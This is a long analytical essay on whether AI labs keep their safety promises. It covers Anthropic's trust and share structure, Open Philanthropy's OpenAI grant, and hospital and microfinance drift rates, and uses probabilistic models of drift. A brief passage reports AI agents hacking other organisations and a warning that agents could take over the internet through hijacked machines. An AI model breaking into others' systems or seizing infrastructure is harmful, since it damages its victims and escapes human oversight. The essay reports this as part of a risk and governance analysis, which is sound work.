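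Some of those arguments concern rivals. Hart and Zingales imagine two companies selling the same product. If one stays clean, it may lose the market to a dirty competitor that does a great deal of damage. It makes money by turning dirty too, and may do less damage than the competitor would have. They ask whether it is acceptable to do bad things that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. Anthropic answered a similar question when it dropped its pause commitment. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI.

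Competition can make good behaviour cheaper, as another of Hart and Zingales's cases shows. Suppose a firm sells ten units, which cost $6 each to make by dirty methods and $8 by clean ones. At a price of $10, it gives up $20 of profit by staying clean. If competition pushes the price down to $7, clean production loses money, so the firm has to close to avoid dirty methods. But closing gives up only the $10 of profit that dirty methods would have earned. Shareholders with a conscience might accept that. The result offers little reassurance about AI labs, because a lab that closed would also lose its safety research and its influence.

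The argument about careless rivals can also apply to countries. Officials who fear that China will overtake the United States have a reason to want American labs to move fast and accept few limits. A lab that already wants to move fast can use the same reasoning. Governments can also punish a lab that refuses to comply.

### Why a limit on profit can make a promise believable

In 1980, long before OpenAI chose to become a non-profit, the legal scholar and economist Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits arise where donors or customers can't easily check what they are getting. Someone who pays a charity to feed strangers abroad won't see the meals. If the charity had owners, they could provide fewer meals and keep the difference. A non-profit can earn a surplus, but the people who control it aren't allowed to pay it out to themselves, so they have less reason to cheat.

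Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer developed this into a formal model in 2001. Suppose an entrepreneur could save $100 by lowering quality without her customers noticing, but doing so would trouble her as much as losing $60. If she owns the business, she gains $40 by cheating. If it is a non-profit, she can enjoy the surplus only indirectly, through a nicer office or a lighter workload. That might be worth $50 to her, so she would lose $10 by cheating and doesn't do it. People have better grounds for trusting her at the non-profit, even though her conscience is the same. Even a fairly selfish entrepreneur may choose to run a non-profit, because donors will give more and staff will work for less.

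This fits the early OpenAI, which asked people to pay for caution that nobody could inspect. It also shows why the size of a profit cap matters. OpenAI at first capped investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before reaching such a limit. A cap that high barely reduces the temptation. Even a strict cap wouldn't restrain a founder whose main ambition is to build AGI first.

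### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A founder who needs investors has to find other restraints. Hart and Zingales consider several, including shares with extra votes, a mission in the company's charter, and a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. Anthropic now uses a version of all three, but Hart and Zingales have doubts about each. For example, courts would struggle to enforce a vague mission, and a board that nobody can remove may protect incompetent managers.

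The lab's charter makes it a public benefit corporation, but the law doesn't specify how directors should balance its stated purpose against profit. Courts seldom second-guess directors' business decisions, and only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance. This legal structure therefore protects directors who want to sacrifice profit for the mission but does little to make other directors do so.

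The choice of directors matters more, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to guard Anthropic's mission, can choose most of them. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe how it works in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Anthropic picked the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms, choose their successors and have no financial stake in the company. They could appoint one of five directors at first, and a majority once Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to replace directors until the board was willing to.

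Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the Trust can't veto a merger. It gets only a few days' notice of some major transactions. OpenAI's directors must also ignore profit when they decide safety questions, whereas Anthropic's trustees and directors may always take profit into account.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because neither Anthropic nor the Trust has published the trust agreement. They disagree even about who appointed which directors. Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei among the Trust's directors and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, among those elected by ordinary shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) lists them the other way round. Loops also found that one of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May 2026 and was still empty in October. Because the Trust hadn't filled that seat, it went about five months without a majority, with three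 directors from the Trust, three from elsewhere, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie.

Nobody has much reason to sue the trustees for neglecting the mission. According to Anthropic's advisers, the company and large, long-term shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

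### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can do too much, though most critics expect them to do too little. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences in private for about twenty years. In July 2021, the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

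Counter-boycotts followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, so the sales that the board had tried to end became harder to stop.

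Fried and Reiter use the term *Ben & Jerry's risk* for the danger that guardians will hurt investors and defeat their own purpose at the same time. They think this happened again at OpenAI in 2023, when 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board gave in. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies.

The paper relies on only two cases, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. The cases also support a different conclusion, that both boards had enough power to start a dispute but not to win it. Unilever kept control of Ben & Jerry's operations and finances, and OpenAI's directors couldn't run the company without its staff. If that was the problem, weakening such boards further won't solve it.

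Anthropic's designers weakened its Trust by including what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably remove the trustees and the directors they chose. Anthropic has not disclosed how large the supermajority must be, though its advisers have said that it grows over time. Fried and Reiter expect investors to use this power only against trustees who behave unreasonably, since few investors would want to override them if humanity were really in danger. That assumes investors would recognise the danger, but the reason for having trustees is that people with a lot of money at stake may not. Fried and Reiter accept that the provision makes it more likely that the trustees will do too little.

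### What the share sale changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new special share that its seven founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose.

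According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so any four of them can decide. Their ordinary shares give them about another 11% of the votes. That leaves less than 39% for everyone else, so investors can no longer outvote the founders, even by acting together.

Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The kill switch that Fried and Reiter described seemed to protect investors from overzealous trustees. The new arrangement also protects the founders and staff, the superstakeholders whose interest in the share price is a concern in *Amoral Drift*. Anthropic's employees could prevail by voting with the founders, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to leave to defeat their board.

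| Who | What they control | Who can replace or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | A majority of the board | The trustees themselves, who elect one another each year, or the founders and employees together |
| Founders | The other directors, and 50.1% of general votes | No outside body while most of them remain |
| Board | The choice of chief executive | The Trust for most seats, the founders for the rest |
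| Other shareholders | Less than 39% of general votes | The founders, who can outvote them |

The founders' control protects well against investors who want weaker promises. The company warns in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But the arrangement does much less to protect the mission from the founders themselves. By Financial Express' figures, each founder kept about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their selfish motive to raise the share price, but they still have an unselfish one because a higher price would fund more charity.

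When most of the founders have gone, their special share will disappear and the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, as The Standard reports in *Who controls powerful AI?* The staggered terms will slow a takeover by a hostile shareholder. In thezvi's view, the Trust will then run Anthropic. He doubts that it is ready, because its members seem to him to have been chosen more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

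### Refusing the Pentagon

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), published by the AI Now Institute on the day Anthropic went public, compares the corporate structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, an ordinary company with no separate body to protect its mission. Lévesque concludes that all three say they want to benefit humanity but resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". If so, Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation have made little difference. But the three companies compete with one another, so it is hard to tell whether weak structures or strong competition explain their behavior. The conclusion is also too sweeping, because Anthropic has kept at least one promise when dropping it would have been easier.

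Anthropic asked for assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). This designation can shut a company out of defence work.

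The government had made two designations under different laws. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled on 27 August 2026 that one was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the California court thought the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

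This is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a real loss to keep a promise. Yet in the same year they withdrew the pause commitment, mainly because of competitors. One reason for the difference may be that the Pentagon made one clear demand, and everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had given in. Competitive pressure affects hundreds of smaller decisions about deadlines and tests, each of which can be reasonably defended.

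Anthropic also had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon than by pausing for a long time. It could keep its other customers if it lost the Pentagon, and investors still bought $81 billion of its shares eight weeks after the appeals ruling. A long pause would have put most of its revenue at risk and let its rivals move ahead. The refusal is therefore only weak evidence about how Anthropic would behave if safety required it to fall behind.

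It also doesn't show that the legal structure worked. Anthropic's managers chose to refuse the Pentagon, so the dispute didn't test whether the trustees could have made reluctant managers refuse. No class of shares would have helped much against the government, which had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June. The appeals ruling may also make some promises harder to keep. A lab can enforce limits on how customers use its models only if it keeps some influence over those models, and the majority treated that influence as a reason to distrust the company.

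### How much the structures raise q

Legal structures protect a lab best against investors, who are only one cause of drift. Suppose a lab with no special structure has a 50% chance of keeping its promises. Suppose also that investors account for 15 percentage points of the 50% chance that it drifts, competition and the founders' own changes of mind for 25, and governments for 10. If founder control and a trust prevent two thirds of the drift caused by investors and none of the rest, q, the chance that the lab keeps its promises, rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

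With the usual figures (A at 2, B at 6 and D at 1), that raises the lab's expected value from +0.5 to +1.2, a worthwhile gain. With B at 3, the earlier estimate for Anthropic without its pause commitment, the value rises from −1.0 to −0.6, and the lab still does more harm than good.

Trustees who could resist the founders would help more. If they also prevented 10 of the 25 points that come from competition and changes of mind, q would reach 0.7. The record so far gives little reason to expect this. The Trust already had the right to choose most of the directors when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, though the trustees may have agreed with the reasons for dropping it. The Trust then left a seat empty for months, and the founders and employees can now overrule it.

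An increase in q of five to fifteen percentage points therefore seems plausible for Anthropic, with the higher figure more likely if the founders stay committed to the mission. OpenAI's conditions may be stronger formally, because a state attorney general can enforce them, but they depend on directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

A higher q may also do less good than the model implies. Fried and Reiter point out that when guardians make one company give up a profitable but dangerous project, companies without guardians will rush to take it over. The first company keeps its promise, but the world is hardly any safer. Trustees can't prevent that, whatever powers their own company gives them.

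## Estimating the chance of drift before founding or funding a lab

Trustees and special shares can raise q, the chance that a lab keeps its promises, but a founder or donor still has to judge what q would be without them. Nobody can measure q in advance, but a founder can estimate the lab's chance of drifting in a single year and compare it with what happened to other organisations that had a mission and needed money.

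### From one year to ten

The *drift hazard*, h, is the chance per year that an organisation which has kept its commitments so far abandons them. If h is 5%, a lab has a 95% chance of keeping its commitments through the first year and, if it does, a 95% chance of keeping them through the second. Its chance of keeping them through both years is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Over n years, the chance is (1 − h)^n.

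| Drift hazard per year | Still keeping its promises after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 8% | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

On the usual figures (A at 2, B at 6 and D at 1), a lab is worth founding only if q is above 0.43. If its promises have to last ten years, the hazard must stay below roughly 8% a year. The q of 0.7 in most of the earlier examples corresponds to about 3.5% a year. Few founders could confidently say whether their own hazard was 3.5% or 8%, yet whether they should go ahead depends on it.

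The number of years matters too, because the labs expect their most valuable work to come late. With a 5% chance of drift each year, a lab falls below the threshold after 16 years.

If the hazard changes from year to year, we multiply together the yearly chances of avoiding drift. Suppose a lab has a hazard of 2% in nine ordinary years and 40% in the year when it takes on a large investor. Its q over the decade is 0.50, and most of the risk comes from that one year. Its founder should worry less about gradual decline and more about what the investor will be able to demand.

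### Success makes drift more likely

A founder who estimates q from all labs like hers will probably get too high a figure. Suppose 30% of new labs reach the frontier, and only 40% of those keep their promises, because they face large offers and fierce rivals. Of the labs that stay small, 95% keep their promises, mostly because nobody offers them much to break them. The overall rate is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.785, far above the threshold.

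But a lab that stays small neither speeds up AI much nor does much for safety, so the relevant rate is the 0.40 for frontier labs, which is just below the threshold. If we count small labs as zero, founding a lab is worth 30% of −0.2, or −0.06. A founder who used 0.785 for frontier labs would have estimated its value at about +0.75.

Real figures from microfinance show the same pattern. Microfinance institutions make small loans to people whom ordinary banks don't serve, and most began as charities or other non-governmental organisations. Since 1992 more than 200 have become banks, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) studied 66 lenders that came under shareholder ownership, on average nine years after their founding. In one large sample it cites, such lenders made up only 5% of the institutions, yet by 2010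 they served almost a quarter of the world's microfinance borrowers.

A donor would therefore have estimated the risk at one in 20 by counting institutions, or nearly one in four by counting borrowers. Some of this difference arose because lenders grew faster once they had shareholders, so their earlier success can't explain all of it.

Taking on shareholders is also not the same as mission drift. D'Espallier and colleagues used each lender's earlier record to predict how it would have developed had it stayed a charity. Interest rates were 3.9 percentage points lower than predicted, which was good for borrowers. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, which could mean that the lenders had moved on to richer customers or that they could finally lend their existing customers as much as they needed. The researchers could not rule out mission drift, but a donor who counted every change of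 ownership as drift would overestimate the risk.

A donor who is betting on a founder's character can also lose that founder when the company succeeds. Noam Wasserman, who studies company founders, told the writer Bennett Voyles that 52% of the founder-CEOs in his data had lost the job by their third round of financing, nearly three quarters of them involuntarily. His paper *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* finds that founders become more likely to lose the job once they finish developing a product or raise money from outsiders. The leading AI labs have not followed this pattern. Altman still runs OpenAI and the Amodeis still run Anthropic, but both labs weakened their promises with those founders in charge.

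### Hospitals and purchased companies

The longest record comes from American hospitals, most of which are non-profits. *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status* (Cutler and Horwitz, 2000) found that 330 of about 5,000 private non-profit hospitals became for-profit companies between 1970 and 1995, or roughly 0.3% a year. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) found a similar rate for 1991 to 2019, with 509 conversions among 5,064 hospitals, though its sample also included government hospitals. At 0.3% a year, a hospital has a 97% chance of remaining a non-profit for ten years.

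Hospitals are a poor guide to AI labs, however. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan 2002) reports that hospitals that converted had typically suffered a major financial decline, and that some would otherwise have closed. Success therefore protected hospitals from conversion, whereas it brings a lab much larger bills. The cause may still be the same, because the reason people most often gave Cutler and Horwitz for converting was a need for capital that donors and lenders wouldn't supply. An AI lab whose costs keep multiplying will run out of willing donors much sooner than a hospital.

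A rate taken from a calm period can also be misleading. About seven hospitals a year converted in the 1970s, but 44 converted in 1995 alone, after changes in how insurers paid for care had worried the whole industry. A donor who used the 1970s rate to predict conversions in 1995 would have underestimated them by a factor of more than six. Similar pressures could raise the risk of drift at every AI lab at once.

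Researchers disagree about how much patients lost. Herpfer and colleagues compared states that made conversion harder with states that didn't, and found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014) describes an earlier study that matched 237 converted hospitals with 631 others. Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) reports that this study found no fall in the quality of care or in the share of poor patients. The newer study's finding deserves more weight because it better separates the effects of conversion from those of the financial trouble that led to it.

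Non-profits can drift without converting to for-profits, so a count of conversions will miss some drift. Cutler and Horwitz noticed that non-profit hospitals began to exploit loopholes in Medicare, the public insurance for older people, a few years after for-profit hospitals did.

The evidence on social-mission companies bought by larger ones consists of individual cases, with no overall rate of mission drift. ECGI's *Can purpose survive the buyer in M&A* contrasts two cases. Coca-Cola finished buying the organic drinks company Honest Tea in 2011 and discontinued its tea in 2022, three years after the founder left. Mars kept the snack company KIND as a separate business and gave its founder a continuing role. B Lab UK's *Acquisitions* cites Innocent Drinks, which earned B Lab's certificate for social and environmental standards five years after Coca-Cola bought it, but B Lab has a reason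 to choose encouraging examples because it runs the certification scheme.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefits of the grant to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and its case for the grant depended on them, although it thought that supporting OpenAI would probably do good in itself. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined top researchers, advanced work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on safety.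 It also thought that planning ten years ahead was very hard, so it preferred to be close to an important lab and react to events.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy would hold an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the term. Before renewing the grant, it would ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

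These questions are sensible, but they are about what OpenAI was already doing. Open Philanthropy did not estimate the chance that OpenAI would change its structure or drop its promises, and it did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI. It expected disagreements with OpenAI's leaders but did not explain what it would do if it lost one.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder to judge OpenAI impartially. They also gave Open Philanthropy unusually good access to information, so it can't easily claim it didn't know what OpenAI's staff expected.

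The three years ended in 2020. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the deeper review, and it made no further grants to OpenAI. OpenAI may have failed the test, as some people infer, but by then it had a for-profit arm and $1 billion from Microsoft, so it had little use for another $10 million a year.

### What the critics warned about

Open Philanthropy listed Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources, so it knew of the best-known objection to OpenAI. Alexander imagined people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and posted the instructions to every household. If someone built it slightly wrong, it would destroy a hemisphere. He thought OpenAI's plan to share its work made sense only if AI improved slowly and was easy to control.

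This was a warning about what would happen if OpenAI *kept* its promise to be open. Alexander hoped it would have some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* came out too late to inform the original grant decision, but Open Philanthropy still had payments to make. Hoffman warned of a race with DeepMind and objected that the grant would take up Karnofsky's time and draw money and talent away from groups that worked directly on safety. He had asked many people who worried about AI, and none would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own view.

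In the model's terms, both critics thought A was high or B was low. Neither predicted that OpenAI would take on investors or that its board would lose a fight with its chief executive. Readers who now treat these essays as forecasts of drift are probably showing hindsight bias. The essays gave Open Philanthropy good reason to doubt OpenAI's strategy but very little help in estimating q.

The best evidence about q was OpenAI's changed position on openness. Open Philanthropy had noticed the change and was pleased, because it shared some of Alexander's doubts. But OpenAI had modified its best-known principle within about 15 months of its launch, and even a donor who approved should have asked how easily OpenAI could change its other principles.

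### Did the money change anything?

*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017) starts from the low price of the seat, a grant equal to only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Later donors and researchers would see the grant and conclude that people who cared about safety approved of OpenAI.

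Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the staff it wanted, and might have offered the seat because it valued Karnofsky's advice. They also pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received. OpenAI spent only about $32 million in 2017, so $10 million a year was substantial. Hoffman answered that this made the grant worse, because it meant Open Philanthropy was paying for OpenAI to grow.

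Defenders of the grant have since argued that OpenAI would have existed without it. They think OpenAI would probably have either run short of money earlier, and so created its for-profit arm before 2019, or got more from its first backers. If they are right, the grant may even have slightly delayed OpenAI's shift toward commercial work.

One critic replied that research is like drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result that impresses investors, $30 million alone buys a 26% chance of at least one such result. But if OpenAI could have spent $200 million anyway, its chance was already 87%, and another $30 million raises it only to 90%. On this argument, the grant's effect depends on how much of the pledged $1 billion OpenAI could have used.

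The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, as Hoffman feared. Some critics believe it encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI, where they sped up its research. Defenders answer that those people also did safety work and gained influence there. Nobody has shown how many of them would have joined OpenAI anyway.

The board seat, which was the main point of the grant, gave Open Philanthropy a say in decisions but no power to block them. Karnofsky objected to the terms of the 2019 restructuring, but the board went ahead. He left in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and lost her seat when he returned.

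Defenders can fairly say that this nearly succeeded, since the directors removed the chief executive for a few days and many observers thought he might not return. Another defence, which one supporter gave in 2023, was that OpenAI's pledge to the Superalignment team had made the grant worthwhile, but OpenAI did not keep that pledge.

### A reasonable estimate in 2017

In 2017 a donor had some reasons to expect a low hazard. OpenAI had no shareholders, a legal duty to its mission, and leaders who took the risks seriously. But its 15-month record was too short to be much evidence. A lab with a 3% annual hazard has a 96% chance of going 15 months without drifting, and a lab with a 10% annual hazard still has an 88% chance.

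The record of hospitals suggested a minimum chance of drift of about 0.3% a year. The record of microfinance suggested a higher chance for organisations that succeed. A quarter of borrowers had lenders that had taken on shareholders, which comes to about 3% a year if spread over ten years. Frontier AI was likely to need far more capital than hospitals or microfinance. OpenAI also competed with DeepMind for staff, and its founders could change their minds, as they had about openness. No outside body had to approve a change of direction in advance.

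In 2017, a hazard of 5–9% a year would have been a reasonable estimate for an OpenAI that reached the frontier. That gives a q of 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years, or roughly even odds. A donor who also counted the cases where OpenAI stayed small might have felt about 80% confident that it would keep its promises, but that figure would not have measured the chance of it keeping them at the frontier. A q of 0.2 would fit what happened later, but little that outsiders knew at the time supported it.

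Nobody could have been sure that OpenAI would do more good than harm. At even odds of drift, the lab itself was worth +0.5 on the usual figures, and between −0.2 and +1.2 across the full range of figures.

Open Philanthropy had a different choice from the founders, however, because OpenAI already existed. What mattered was how much the grant changed. Each percentage point that the board seat added to q was worth 0.07, since B and D add up to 7. That is enough to make up for a 3.5% increase in A. If Karnofsky could raise q by two points, the grant was worth making as long as the money and the endorsement increased A by less than 7%. (If the money also made OpenAI more likely to reach the frontier, the level of q matters again.)

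An experienced director who visited every week might well have managed two points, so the grant was a defensible bet on influence. But its terms were weak. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by the influence it would have over OpenAI, yet the only formal power it is known to have obtained was one board seat, which the other members could outvote.

### Terms that would have limited the loss

Paying in stages helps a donor most when the lab still needs the money. Open Philanthropy was already paying OpenAI yearly, but it announced no conditions that would stop the next payment. Even with such conditions, it could have withheld at most the last $10 million when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019. That would have saved Open Philanthropy some money but done little to restrain OpenAI, because Microsoft's $1 billion investment would have made up for the loss many times over.

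A right to refuse certain changes would have been more useful. The chocolate company Tony's Chocolonely has created a "golden share" that can block any legal change to the definition of its mission, according to B Lab UK. OpenAI had no shares in 2017, but its bylaws could have required an outside body's consent before it altered its purpose or gave investors a stake in its profits. The best evidence that such rights work comes from Herpfer and colleagues, who found that hospitals were substantially less likely to convert in states with higher legal hurdles, which often included approval by the attorney general or a health agency.

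If a consent right had raised q from 0.5 to 0.6, it would have added 0.7 to the lab's value, the same gain as if Karnofsky had raised q by ten percentage points through persuasion. The right would also have needed a holder other than Karnofsky, whose seat depended on his own circumstances. An institution with no stake in a rival lab could have kept the right after he left.

Consent rights cover only changes that have to be made in writing. A bylaw about OpenAI's purpose would not have got the Superalignment team the chips it was promised. The hospital cases suggest writing specific amounts into the contract for promises like that one. Cutler and Horwitz found that sellers often said the buyer had promised to keep services such as emergency rooms open, but that the promise was vague or unwritten. Sloan describes three teaching hospitals whose sale contracts set aside specific resources for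 teaching and for treating the poor. Their teaching did not suffer, but all three were doing well financially, and the contracts had not been tested in a bad year.

Open Philanthropy could also have promised to publish its final review. A critical review might have strained its relations with OpenAI, whose staff had checked the grant announcement before publication. But anyone who had taken the grant as an endorsement would have learned in 2020 whether the endorsement still held.

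OpenAI might have refused all of this, since it didn't badly need the money. But if Hoffman was right that it wanted the endorsement, Open Philanthropy had something to bargain with. Open Philanthropy would also have learned something from a refusal. In 2017 OpenAI had no investors to object to a consent right, so agreeing to one would never be easier.

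## When it is too early or too late to judge a lab

Open Philanthropy planned to review its grant to OpenAI after three years. That review could have shown whether OpenAI's leaders had listened to Karnofsky, but not whether OpenAI had lowered the risk of catastrophe, because in 2020 most of the benefit its founders promised was still to come.

### Why the sign is hard to date

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a lab has kept its promises. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 8% with a lab that keeps its promises and 11% with one that drifts, as in the earlier figures, and that we think both kinds of lab equally likely. If the dangerous period then passes safely, the chance that the lab kept its promises rises from 50% to only 51%, because the world would probably have survived either kind. Most of that period may still lie ahead, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is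 even weaker evidence.

We would learn more from a catastrophe, but even that would only lower the chance to 42%. It would also come too late to help anyone decide whom to fund, and there might be no survivors to learn from it.

Near misses arrive sooner, but they are better evidence of how dangerous AI has become than of which labs are faithful to their missions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September against dismissing the attack on Hugging Face because no one was hurt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines. By September Google had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in disclosing that its models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. How each lab's cases came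 to light is more useful for judging the labs. Anthropic discovered three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs, while Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

The years that matter most may have only just begun. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Anthropic had a pause commitment during the years when a pause would have achieved least, and withdrew it a few months before he concluded that slowing down had become necessary.

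### Musk v. OpenAI

Courts can't wait decades to see how a lab turns out. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in August 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

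Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, FindLaw explains. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jurors found he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed. He could also have lost if he had not known but should have, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026).

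The two sides disagreed about when the time limit for suing began to run. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and it set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he hadn't known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He told the jury that he came to understand the change in three phases, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) thought his old tweets and emails suggested he had felt that way years earlier.

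Musk had an obvious motive to choose a late date, but gradual drift makes it hard for any supporter to time a complaint. If a donor complains after the first small change, the lab can say that nothing important has happened, but if he waits until the change is unmistakable, it can say he knew all along.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one" and accused Musk of saving up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, stressed that there was no finding on breach of trust. Molo is right, since the jurors decided what Musk knew and when, and never reached the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict therefore neither vindicates the restructuring nor supports Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders stole a charity. Musk said he would appeal, although the judge had found "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's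 finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

The time limit for Musk to sue started when he had notice of the change, because defendants need to know at some point that they can no longer be sued. Judging the change by its outcome has to wait until its effects on the risk of catastrophe are known. By August 2024 it was too late for Musk to sue, but historians can't yet say whether the change made the world more dangerous.

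### Updating one step at a time

People who need to judge a lab before its long-term record is known can reach an interim verdict by estimating the chance that it will keep its core promises and revising that estimate whenever the lab does something revealing.

A reader might start with odds of 1 to 1 that a lab is faithful. If a drifting lab is twice as likely as a faithful one to weaken a commitment, seeing the lab do so lowers the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3. If a faithful lab is three times as likely as a drifting one to make a large sacrifice for safety, later seeing the lab do that triples the odds to 3 to 2, a probability of 3/5.

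On the usual figures, a lab is worth backing if this probability is above 0.43. The verdict therefore turned against the lab after the first event and back in its favour after the second. Each verdict was right at the time. The final probability would have been the same if the events had happened in the opposite order, but a supporter might have made different choices along the way.

Choosing the ratios is the difficult part. Each one compares two guesses, and it helps to make them separately. If 60% of drifting labs would loosen a particular policy in a given year and 30% of faithful ones would, the ratio is two. Critics often guess only how likely a drifting lab is to make the change. But a faithful lab will also drop a rule that has stopped working, so the ratio for that change may be close to one.

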